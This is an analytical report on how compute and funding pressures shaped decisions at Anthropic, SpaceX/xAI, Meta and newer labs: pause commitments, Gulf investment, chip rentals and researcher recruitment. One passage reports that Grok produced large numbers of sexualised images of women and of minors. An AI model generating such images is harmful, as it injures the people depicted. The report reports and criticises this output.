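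Amodei added details on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists five elements that he wants in legislation: required risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Critics had attacked Anthropic in October over a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable".

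Anthropic is carrying out three measures without waiting for a law:

1. It gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei calls this experimental.
3. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. The main purposes were to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment.

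The six-week delay is the most significant of the three, and it resembles the pause that the old policy would have required if security was not ready. But Anthropic decided when to delay and for how long, and no published rule requires it to delay again. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay probably cost little money, because Anthropic could use the chips for other work. The 14-day wait is a mild restriction. If Anthropic trained four such models in a year, it would wait 56 days, and its researchers could keep using the previous model throughout.

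Representative Ro Khanna said the September plan "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu welcomed the outside evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its own models.

### Whether compute was a reason

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the introduction to the new policy mentions compute, suppliers or investors as a reason for the change. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* discusses the policy alongside the company's rising value and implies a connection, but doesn't show one. The table combines the post's dates with those of Anthropic's main compute commitments.

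| Date | Safety decision | Funding and compute |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First policy, with a promise to pause | Company worth about $4 billion |
| May 2025 | Last version with the promise | |
| September 2025 | | Company worth $183 billion |
| December 2025 | | Minimum compute purchases of about $55 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | | Funding round closes at a value of $380 billion |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws the promise | |
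| April 2026 | Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Term of the $114.5 billion Google contract begins |
| May 2026 | | Term of the $110 billion Amazon contract begins; Anthropic raises $65 billion at a value of $965 billion |
| June 2026 | General release of Claude Fable 5 | Minimum compute purchases reach $265.6 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic reveals the six-week delay | Share listing raises $81.3 billion |

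Anthropic's value rose so quickly that almost any decision it made in 2026 would have followed a record valuation, so the order of events in the blog proves little. The February funding round also closed 12 days before the withdrawal, so investors paid the higher price while the promise was formally still in force, though they may have known that Anthropic was about to drop it.

The compute contracts are somewhat better evidence of a connection, because minimum purchases rose almost fivefold in the six months around the change. A supplier or lender deciding whether to rely on Anthropic for ten years would have reason to dislike a promise to stop training indefinitely. Anthropic orders capacity so far ahead that it was probably planning some of these purchases in February. But a contract's start date may not be when the companies negotiated it, and no public document shows that a supplier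 asked for the change or that Anthropic's directors discussed it in connection with compute.

The evidence that competition was a motive is more direct. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards in response to rivals before it signed most of its present contracts, in the footnote to its May 2025 policy. When it withdrew the promise, an executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI developers continue despite the danger because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing less responsible companies, as quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He was writing personally and about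 the whole industry, but Anthropic's announcement did not mention commercial incentives.

Competition is therefore the best-supported explanation, and Anthropic expected no relief from it partly because regulation was missing. Compute may have contributed indirectly, since a lab that falls behind loses the revenue it uses to buy chips, but that connection is too weak to make the February change a clear case of crowding out. The contracts better explain why Anthropic is unlikely to restore the promise. It can afford a short pause, but the old policy could have required it to pause until it reached a level of security it did not know how to achieve, and it would have owed its suppliers the minimum payments throughout.

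### The refusal to drop limits on military use

Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause in the same month that it was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude a company's products from military purchasing.

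On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, although a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

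Anthropic could have lost most of its chips if the dispute had led the government to make Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between its business and Anthropic's. All three sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Amodei wrote in October that the company's stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future", though he did not link this to suppliers.

The suppliers did not withdraw. The current terms of Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon took effect within about three months of the dispute, and by September it had also agreed to rent chips from SpaceX, another military contractor. The known losses were in sales and political goodwill. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon signed deals with competitors that accepted fewer restrictions. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, although Semafor's *Anthropic takes the path of most resistance*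 attributes them to a separate dispute over how well Anthropic had secured Fable. The opinion piece argues that both disputes were avoidable and that a compromise was available.

Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite a serious threat to its business, which is evidence that it does not give up every commitment under pressure. It is weaker evidence about compute, because nobody offered Anthropic chips in exchange for dropping the limits. Anthropic's support for US export controls on chips bound for China is more relevant. Amodei wrote that this support had caused problems with industry partners "who hold very different views and on whom we are very dependent". He did not name them, but chipmakers lose sales under such controls. If his account is right, Anthropic has kept a position that some of its suppliers dislike.

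### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but judged it too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* supported this concern in June. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

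In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Amodei counts from February, when the company first had models of this class, to June, when it publicly released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead, and that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational".

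Anthropic was already short of chips, which may also have made the restriction easier to accept. It could not have offered a popular new model to everyone without taking chips from its other customers or from research. The timing fits both explanations, because by June Anthropic had better safeguards and new contracts for compute.

But scarcity does not explain the form of the release well. A company that was only short of chips could have used a waiting list or sold access to whoever paid most. Anthropic instead chose organisations that would use the model for defence, and it released Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Those choices make sense if hacking was the main concern. Scarcity is more useful for judging how much Anthropic gave up. If customers were already buying all the capacity it was willing to sell, holding back Mythos lost it less revenue than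 Amodei's remark suggests, and most of the sacrifice was in its lead over competitors.

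## Anthropic's decisions to accept Gulf money and rent chips from SpaceX

In July 2025, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although he expected this to enrich dictators. In May 2026, while still withholding Mythos from the public, Anthropic eased its chip shortage by renting an entire data centre from SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI.

### What Anthropic had said about authoritarian governments

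In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Otherwise, he feared, authoritarian states might overpower democracies or use AI to abuse their own citizens. In a later passage quoted by Platformer, he argued that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders and that there are limits to how inhumane most people will be, but that AI systems would remove those limits. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper, described in The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), that democracies must lead in developing and using AI. The paper was mostly about China, but its argument applied to authoritarian governments in general.

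When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for national security reasons, according to The American Bazaar, which cites CNBC.

None of this was a promise to refuse Gulf investment. Amodei's principle was about who controls AI, and a company can take an investor's money without giving up control. The reported refusal applied only to Saudi Arabia, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had a rule against taking money from any Gulf state. But it suggests that Anthropic cared where its money came from, even when the investor would have held only a small stake.

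### The argument in Amodei's memo

Amodei explained the new approach to staff in a Slack message in July 2025, which Wired obtained. Anthropic was about to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. His argument had four steps:

1. The Middle East has "easily $100B or more" to invest, and Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without access to that money.
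2. Taking the money would help dictators get richer. Amodei called this "a real downside", but he thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.
3. Giving these governments AI hardware would be far more dangerous than giving them profits, because they could use powerful AI to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. Anthropic would therefore accept only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" and would not build data centres in the region.
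4. Investors might ask for more than a financial return. Anthropic should find out how much it could raise without agreeing to other demands, and then "hold firm if they ask".

Amodei would have preferred that no AI company depend on Gulf money. Tangermann reports in *So Much for Ethical AI* that Amodei blamed a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by working ever more closely with the region. Since nobody had prevented that race, Amodei wrote, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company". Anthropic later gave much the same reason when it withdrew its promise to pause, saying that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on.

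He was more positive about selling Claude in the region, as long as Anthropic enforced its usage policy and built no data centres there. He predicted the press would accuse the company of hypocrisy, and dismissed this as a "comms headache".

The distinction between money and hardware is reasonable, since a shareholder in Abu Dhabi cannot seize chips in Texas, but it does not limit how much investors earn. Anthropic shares bought for $1 billion in February 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, would have been worth almost $4 billion when it listed at about $1.5 trillion, ignoring dilution from shares issued in between.

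### Which Gulf funds invested

Anthropic has named two state-backed funds in announcing its funding rounds: the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that was also among the first shareholders in OpenAI's Stargate.

| Round | Amount raised | Anthropic's value afterwards | Gulf funds named |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA, as a significant investor |
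| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, as a co-leader of the round, and QIA, as a significant investor |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, as a significant investor |

The announcements do not give the size of either fund's investment or any rights that came with it. Maceda reported in *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* that QIA confirmed its investment in the September round but not the amount. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that QIA saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for business and coding, and saw language models as infrastructure, like mobile networks. Those are ordinary commercial reasons and fit Amodei's description of a purely financial investment.

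The Gulf funds' stakes in Anthropic are probably small. Investors in the February round together bought about 8 percent of the company, and those in each of the other two rounds bought about 7 percent. Anthropic's prospectus named only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders, and Asianet Newsable explains that the company did not have to name most investors with less than 5 percent. But the funds may have negotiated rights to receive financial information or to join later rounds, as investors in private companies often do.

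MGX has closer ties to a government's security services than most investors do. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security chief and chairs the AI company G42, a founding partner in MGX. The Intercept cites press reports and academic research that link him to the surveillance and hacking of dissidents. It also found internet records suggesting that both MGX and G42 had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude, though such records can't show what the staff used it for. If the two companies are customers, Anthropic may one day have to enforce its ban on abusive surveillance against G42 or against MGX, its own shareholder.

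### Whether the need for capital changed Anthropic's mind

Amodei's memo is more direct evidence of motive than anything in the record of Anthropic's promise to pause. He wrote it to colleagues before the investments and gave the need for capital as his reason for accepting something he thought harmful. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote. This suggests that he would have avoided Gulf money if he could have raised as much elsewhere, which is usually the hardest part of the crowding-out hypothesis to prove. He expected bad press, so he may have written with a leak in mind, but then he would have had little reason to exaggerate how much the money mattered.

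The published extracts mention capital and the frontier but not chips. But compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, and Anthropic said it would use some of the February money to expand its infrastructure. Competition also contributed, because Anthropic needed so much capital largely to keep up with labs that were raising as much as they could. OpenAI was already working with Gulf investors, including MGX on Stargate.

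It is less clear that Anthropic needed the Gulf money in the end. In June 2026 it still held over 90 percent of the money it had raised, so it could have paid its bills up to then without either fund. Amodei couldn't have known this in July 2025, when Anthropic expected about $4 billion of revenue for the year and was last valued at $61.5 billion. A large cash balance also helps persuade suppliers to sign multiyear contracts. But Amodei's claim that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital now looks too pessimistic.

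Anthropic relaxed a principle here but does not appear to have broken a specific promise. It also seems to have kept the limit in the memo. In May 2026 it said it would add computing capacity abroad by "partnering with democratic countries" whose laws and supply chains could support it.

### Whether a passive investor can have influence

Anthropic's best defence is that the Gulf funds have almost no formal power over it. The founders hold just over half of the general vote, so a fund that owned 2 percent of the publicly traded class of shares would have only about 1 percent of that vote. The Intercept, which is very critical of the investment, also describes the UAE's influence as probably limited.

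Amodei himself gave the main reply to this defence. He wrote that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give these governments "some soft power", and he worried that Anthropic might not get the largest investments without agreeing to other things. An investor doesn't need votes for this kind of influence. Suppose a fund has invested $1 billion and might invest $5 billion next year. Anthropic would risk losing the $5 billion if it criticised the fund's government or blocked one of that government's agencies from using Claude, even if nobody from the fund had said anything.

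MGX invested in a second round within four months, so Amodei was right to expect repeat investment. But the May round was Anthropic's largest up to then, and its announcement doesn't name QIA, which suggests that neither Gulf fund was indispensable. The public listing in November further weakened the funds' bargaining position, since Anthropic can now sell shares to anyone. There is no public evidence that either fund has asked Anthropic to change a policy.

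Anthropic has probably lost some credibility by taking the investment. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who supports limits on chip exports to China, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake makes Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism look like "a cynical policy position". That is too harsh a judgment of Anthropic's motives, because the company has supported those export controls even though they annoyed suppliers it depends on. But Anthropic will find it harder to persuade governments to keep chips from China's authoritarian government while it makes money for Abu Dhabi's.

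### Why Anthropic rented from a competitor's owner

Anthropic needed SpaceX's chips because it had badly underestimated demand. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei told developers in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026. Amodei had accepted this risk when he chose to order less compute than he might need. Anthropic had begun to ration access to Claude, which frustrated customers.

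Anthropic's usual suppliers could not add capacity quickly enough. Amazon was due to deliver nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year, and new capacity from Google and Broadcom would start to arrive in 2027. Within a month, SpaceX could provide all of Colossus 1, its first data centre in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled one of the main usage limits on its coding tool for most paying subscribers.

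SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays in data transfer and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Musk said xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. Earlier in the year he had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but after meeting the company's senior staff he wrote that nobody had set off his "evil detector" (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*).

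SpaceX's surplus of chips explains the first deal better than the expansion that followed. By June the contracts also covered part of Colossus 2, where xAI was training its next Grok model, so Anthropic was renting capacity that a competitor could have used itself.

### How the contracts grew

The price has more than doubled since the first contracts, as the companies' filings and a Reuters report show.

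| Published | Monthly price at full capacity | Total, into 2029 | When either side can first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About $44–46 billion | After three months, or about August 2026 |
| September 2026 | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | Not reported |
| October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | January 2027 for one contract and March 2027 for the other |

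The June and October figures come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. The September figure comes from a Reuters report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Under the October terms, SpaceX could take back the first contract's chips in April 2027 and the rest by about June.

Musk wrote on 28 May that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period and had told Anthropic it "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He promised a "reasonable off-ramp". The October terms gave Anthropic more security for the winter but removed its option to leave sooner.

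This flexibility is expensive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic didn't name the supplier, but SpaceX received almost exactly that amount in the same quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

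Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but SpaceX will be able to give notice before much of that capacity exists. Of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in commitments, about $214 billion is cancellable or depends on conditions such as a partner finding finance or a building. Nearly all of that spending comes after September 2027. At the full price, the SpaceX contracts will cost $9.3 billion a quarter, close to the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Because the chips are expensive, the contracts will provide a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power than of its costs, but losing them within a few months would still force it to limit customers or research.

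SpaceX also has a lot of revenue at stake. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the customer Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and that by November more than half came from renting compute to Anthropic and Google. However, SpaceX told US regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models. If that is still true, Anthropic's large payments give it little leverage over SpaceX, since another customer would pay instead.

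In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the rental would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report that either company had given notice.

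### Whether SpaceX can take the chips back over Anthropic's conduct

Soon after the deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX kept the right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that harmed humanity. Fortune noted that this condition was not in the companies' announcement, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. The terms both companies have since described to investors include the 90-day notice but no condition about harm to humanity. SpaceX argued in June that it did not have to file the contracts, so they could contain such a clause without the public knowing.

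A conduct clause would matter mainly until the initial periods end. Before then, SpaceX could take back the chips only under such a clause or if Anthropic breached the contract. From early 2027, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice for any reason, including a dislike of how Claude behaves or of something Amodei has said, so a conduct clause would only let it act sooner. Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harming humanity, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

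A supplier that could withdraw chips from a dangerous model might be a useful check in principle, since few outsiders can stop a frontier lab from doing anything. Musk is badly placed to provide that check because he owns a competitor that would gain from Anthropic's loss, and he answers to no regulator or independent board on what harms humanity. His company's own record is also poor. Early in 2026, Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as well as sexualised images of minors, and regulators on three continents opened investigations.

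The SpaceX contracts are weaker evidence of crowding out than the Gulf memo, because Anthropic had never promised to avoid competitors' data centres and no document shows that it changed a safety policy to get the chips. They are harder to reconcile with its reason for staying at the frontier, which is that less careful developers would otherwise lead. Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, which owns xAI, a less careful developer judging by Grok's record. xAI cannot train on the chips while Anthropic rents them, but the rent can help SpaceX build more. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, and Musk expects to add around 10 more in 2027, some of which xAI could use for Grok.

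## Meta's use of compute to recruit researchers

Meta can pay for its data centres largely from advertising profits on Facebook and Instagram, so it depends less on outside investors than OpenAI or Anthropic does. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used that advantage to recruit researchers, offering them very high pay and promising more chips per researcher than they would find anywhere else.

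### The hiring campaign of 2025

In spring 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the latest of its openly downloadable language models, and it was poorly received. Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the company's AI organisation around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the division. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Meta also wanted the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team.

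The newsletter article *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reported that Meta had hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other AI companies, including 10 from OpenAI. More followed over the next year.

| Former employer | Some of the people Meta hired |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT; Trapit Bansal, who worked on its reasoning models; later Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung |
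| Google | Jack Rae, a technical lead for pretraining; three engineers behind a Gemini model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Apple | Ruoming Pang, head of its language model team, and two of his staff |
| Safe Superintelligence | Daniel Gross, its chief executive |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, both co-founders |

Reported pay varies widely. WIRED's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* described packages of up to $300 million over four years and at least 10 very large offers to OpenAI staff. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few leadership roles came with offers of $100 million. Fortune (2025) put Pang's package at over $200 million, which SemiAnalysis considered typical of offers to top researchers. Zuckerberg said that many of the published figures were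 wrong but did not provide the correct ones.

### How much compute each researcher might have

In a July 2025 interview with Lessin (2025), *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook*, Zuckerberg said he wanted a team of "50 or 70" top researchers, small enough for each person to understand the whole project. He expected them to have "by far the most compute per researcher". He said recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now they told him, "I want the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs."

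He also argued that the pay was small compared with the cost of the chips. If 70 researchers each received $200 million over four years, Meta would pay them $3.5 billion a year. Meta may spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. Even this generous estimate of the researchers' pay is under 3 percent of that amount. A researcher who helps Meta use its chips slightly better could be worth the money.

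Meta's largest cluster, Prometheus in Ohio, gives a rough idea of compute per researcher. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and will have about a million when complete. A million GPUs divided among 50 to 70 people is about 14,000 to 20,000 per person. OpenAI had 600 GPUs in total, each far weaker, when Sutskever asked for more in 2017.

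This calculation assumes that the cluster is finished, that the team stays at the size Zuckerberg wanted in 2025, and that nobody else uses the chips. None of these assumptions is quite true. In May 2026, for example, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write tasks for training its models. If they count as part of the team, the figure falls to about 330 GPUs per person.

Meta's advantage also depends on which of its competitors' researchers are counted. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had about 1.75 times as much compute as Meta's lab at the end of 2025. Meta would have more per researcher only if OpenAI shared its compute among more than about 1.75 times as many people. It probably does, but a fair comparison would have to count only OpenAI's top researchers too. Zuckerberg's claim thus depends mainly on Meta keeping its core team small.

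### Why researchers want chips, and why some refused them

An idea that improves a small model may fail on a large one, so a researcher eventually needs a large experiment to test it. Suppose she has ten ideas and each needs 1,000 GPUs for a week. Testing them all takes ten weeks with 1,000 GPUs but only one with 10,000, which leaves her nine weeks to follow up the best results. The larger cluster also makes it less likely that a competitor will publish her idea while she waits for chips.

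Meta's recruiters used this argument. Zuckerberg told candidates they would not have to worry about access to GPUs, according to Telecomlive's *Meta offering OpenAI researchers up to $300 million*. He told Lessin in an interview that the press had underreported compute as a reason to join. He had an interest in saying so, since it makes his recruits look less mercenary. In the same interview, he said the chance to build a lab from scratch was also an attraction.

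It is hard to tell how much the chips helped Meta recruit researchers, because Meta also offered extraordinary pay. OpenAI lost ten people to Meta despite having more compute in total, which suggests that a lab's total compute was not the deciding factor. Researchers may have moved because of the share of chips they would each get, or because of pay as high as $200 million.

Some people turned Meta down. Several candidates told WIRED that they thought they would have more impact at OpenAI, and SemiAnalysis reported that people at OpenAI had refused offers of $1 billion. By August 2025, Field was asking in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025) whether Meta could keep the people it had recruited. One of three people Meta took from OpenAI's compute team in April 2026 had left by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure organisation, according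 to Kan and colleagues.

### How labs ration chips

A researcher's share of the chips can change after she joins, because executives keep deciding which projects should get them. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said that the "pain" of deciding how to allocate compute was growing even though OpenAI's supply was growing too. OpenAI did not have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems.

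Shortly after OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, Brockman called the Sora models incredible but said they belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and that it was hard to sustain both with limited compute. OpenAI kept its image generator because it runs on the GPT architecture and so benefits from work on the main models. Research on Sora continued only for use in robotics. When compute is short, a project that shares the technology of the lab's main product is therefore safer than one that is just as promising scientifically but doesn't share it.

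The same rule could hurt safety research that needs its own models or methods. OpenAI's managers had refused chips to its Superalignment team in 2023 and 2024. But Brockman was explaining a choice between products and did not say how safety teams fared. He presented the decision as a bet on which technology would lead to AGI, so scientific judgement also played a part.

At Meta, researchers compete for compute with the advertising business that pays for it. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Compute* reported in July 2026 that most of Meta's new capacity went to the superintelligence lab. SemiAnalysis also believed that Meta wanted to make the systems that choose advertisements more than ten times as complex, which would take a lot of compute to train and serve. Better advertising brings in money almost immediately, while a new model might not.

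Meta was also planning a business that would sell spare computing power to other companies, as SpaceX does. The Decoder took this as a sign that building better models no longer justified using all of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis disagreed, because the option to sell capacity makes it less risky for Meta to order more. Kan and colleagues expected short rentals to do the lab little harm, but thought that a long contract that didn't let Meta take the chips back would show that the company was losing its resolve. Such a contract would take away much of what Zuckerberg had offered researchers who joined for the chips.

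### How new companies got their chips

A researcher who leaves a large lab to start a company has to find compute before she can repeat the work she did there. Two companies founded by people who left OpenAI solved this problem by taking chips and investment from the same suppliers.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In April 2025 Google's cloud business agreed to sell it access to TPUs. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Nvidia both invested, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. The company then relied mainly on TPUs until July 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) announced that it would invest again and supply its new Vera Rubin systems. The deal will increase Safe Superintelligence's compute about tenfold. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment,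 but Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) put it at $5 billion.

Sutskever said that the company had research "worthy of scaling up", the stage at which a small lab usually needs a big supplier. Before investing, Nvidia got what its announcement called rare access to that research, which the company had kept secret. Larger labs had similarly shared technology with the cloud providers that the FTC studied. Nvidia and the company will also work together on Nvidia's future computing platforms. The announcement describes no change to the company's goal or safety plans.

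Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which lets developers customise open models. Nvidia invested in 2025 and again in March 2026, when Thinking Machines agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027 (Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026)). The Next Web (2026) reported a Financial Times estimate that the chips alone were worth tens of billions of dollars. A month later, Google Cloud (2026) announced it would rent Thinking Machines more Nvidia chips. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) cited a report that this deal was worth several billion dollars.

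In September Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5–6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia's $2.5–3 billion would cover at most about 15 percent of a $20 billion order for its chips. Thinking Machines would have to get the rest from customers or other investors, so it has the same reason as the larger labs to grow quickly.

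Thinking Machines Lab's chip deals did not stop people leaving. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reported Metz's move in August, five months after the gigawatt agreement. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that a third of the team had left by November, some for Meta. The lab's Vera Rubin chips had not yet arrived, whereas Meta already had a large cluster running. The departures fit Zuckerberg's argument, but Meta's ability to pay more could also explain them.

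New companies can therefore get large numbers of chips if their founders are famous enough. These companies still depend on Nvidia and Google, which also supply their much larger competitors.

### The people who finance, buy and build compute

Meta also recruited people to obtain the chips. In January 2026 Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, an organisation that he expects to build tens of gigawatts of capacity this decade and eventually hundreds or more. According to TechRider.ro's *Meta lansează „Meta Compute”, o inițiativă pentru dezvoltarea infrastructurii AI*, Santosh Janardhan runs the data centres and their technical design, while Daniel Gross leads a new group that plans capacity and negotiates with suppliers. Both work with Dina Powell McCormick, a former adviser to President Trump with a background in finance, whom Meta appointed president and vice-chair that month.

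Meta hired Gross, who had run an AI lab, to lead its AI products, but within about six months he was planning how much compute to buy. His move and Powell McCormick's rank both suggest that Meta treats compute as a priority. The two appointments fit resource dependence theory well, though they do not show that anyone responsible for safety lost influence as a result.

The money these people manage has grown fast. Meta budgeted up to $72 billion for capital spending in 2025, and it may spend about twice that on AI infrastructure alone in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, it contracted for more than 5 gigawatts from cloud companies and data centre owners in the first half of 2026, in addition to what it was building itself. In February 2026 it agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips (Meta, 2026). Most of this money pays for equipment and buildings, so it is a poor guide to the number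 of new jobs. Over the same period Meta laid off many other employees, reportedly to help pay for the infrastructure.

### Safety policy and open release

Meta published its main safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, before the hiring campaign. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a "critical" risk of catastrophe that the company could not reduce, and not to release a model that it rated a high risk. Meta itself judges whether a model has reached either level. None of the hires or chip contracts shows that Meta broke either promise.

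Risk review changed more visibly. NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments for new features in its apps. Until then, people had done most of these assessments. The plan predates the new lab, so the recruitment drive cannot have caused it. Meta was already spending heavily on chips, which could explain the plan, but a wish to release features faster explains it at least as well.

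The clearest change was in open release, which means publishing a model's weights so anyone can download and run it. Zuckerberg still planned two more versions of Llama when he announced the lab in a memo, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. But in April 2026, the lab kept its first model, Muse Spark, closed.

The need to pay for compute may have contributed to Meta's decision to close the model, because a company can charge more easily for a model that customers cannot download. Meta sells access to the next version, Muse Spark 1.1. But Zuckerberg gave a different reason in July 2025, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Closing a model also keeps competitors from copying it. The larger compute budget and the closed model came in the same year, but nothing Meta has published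 shows that one led to the other.

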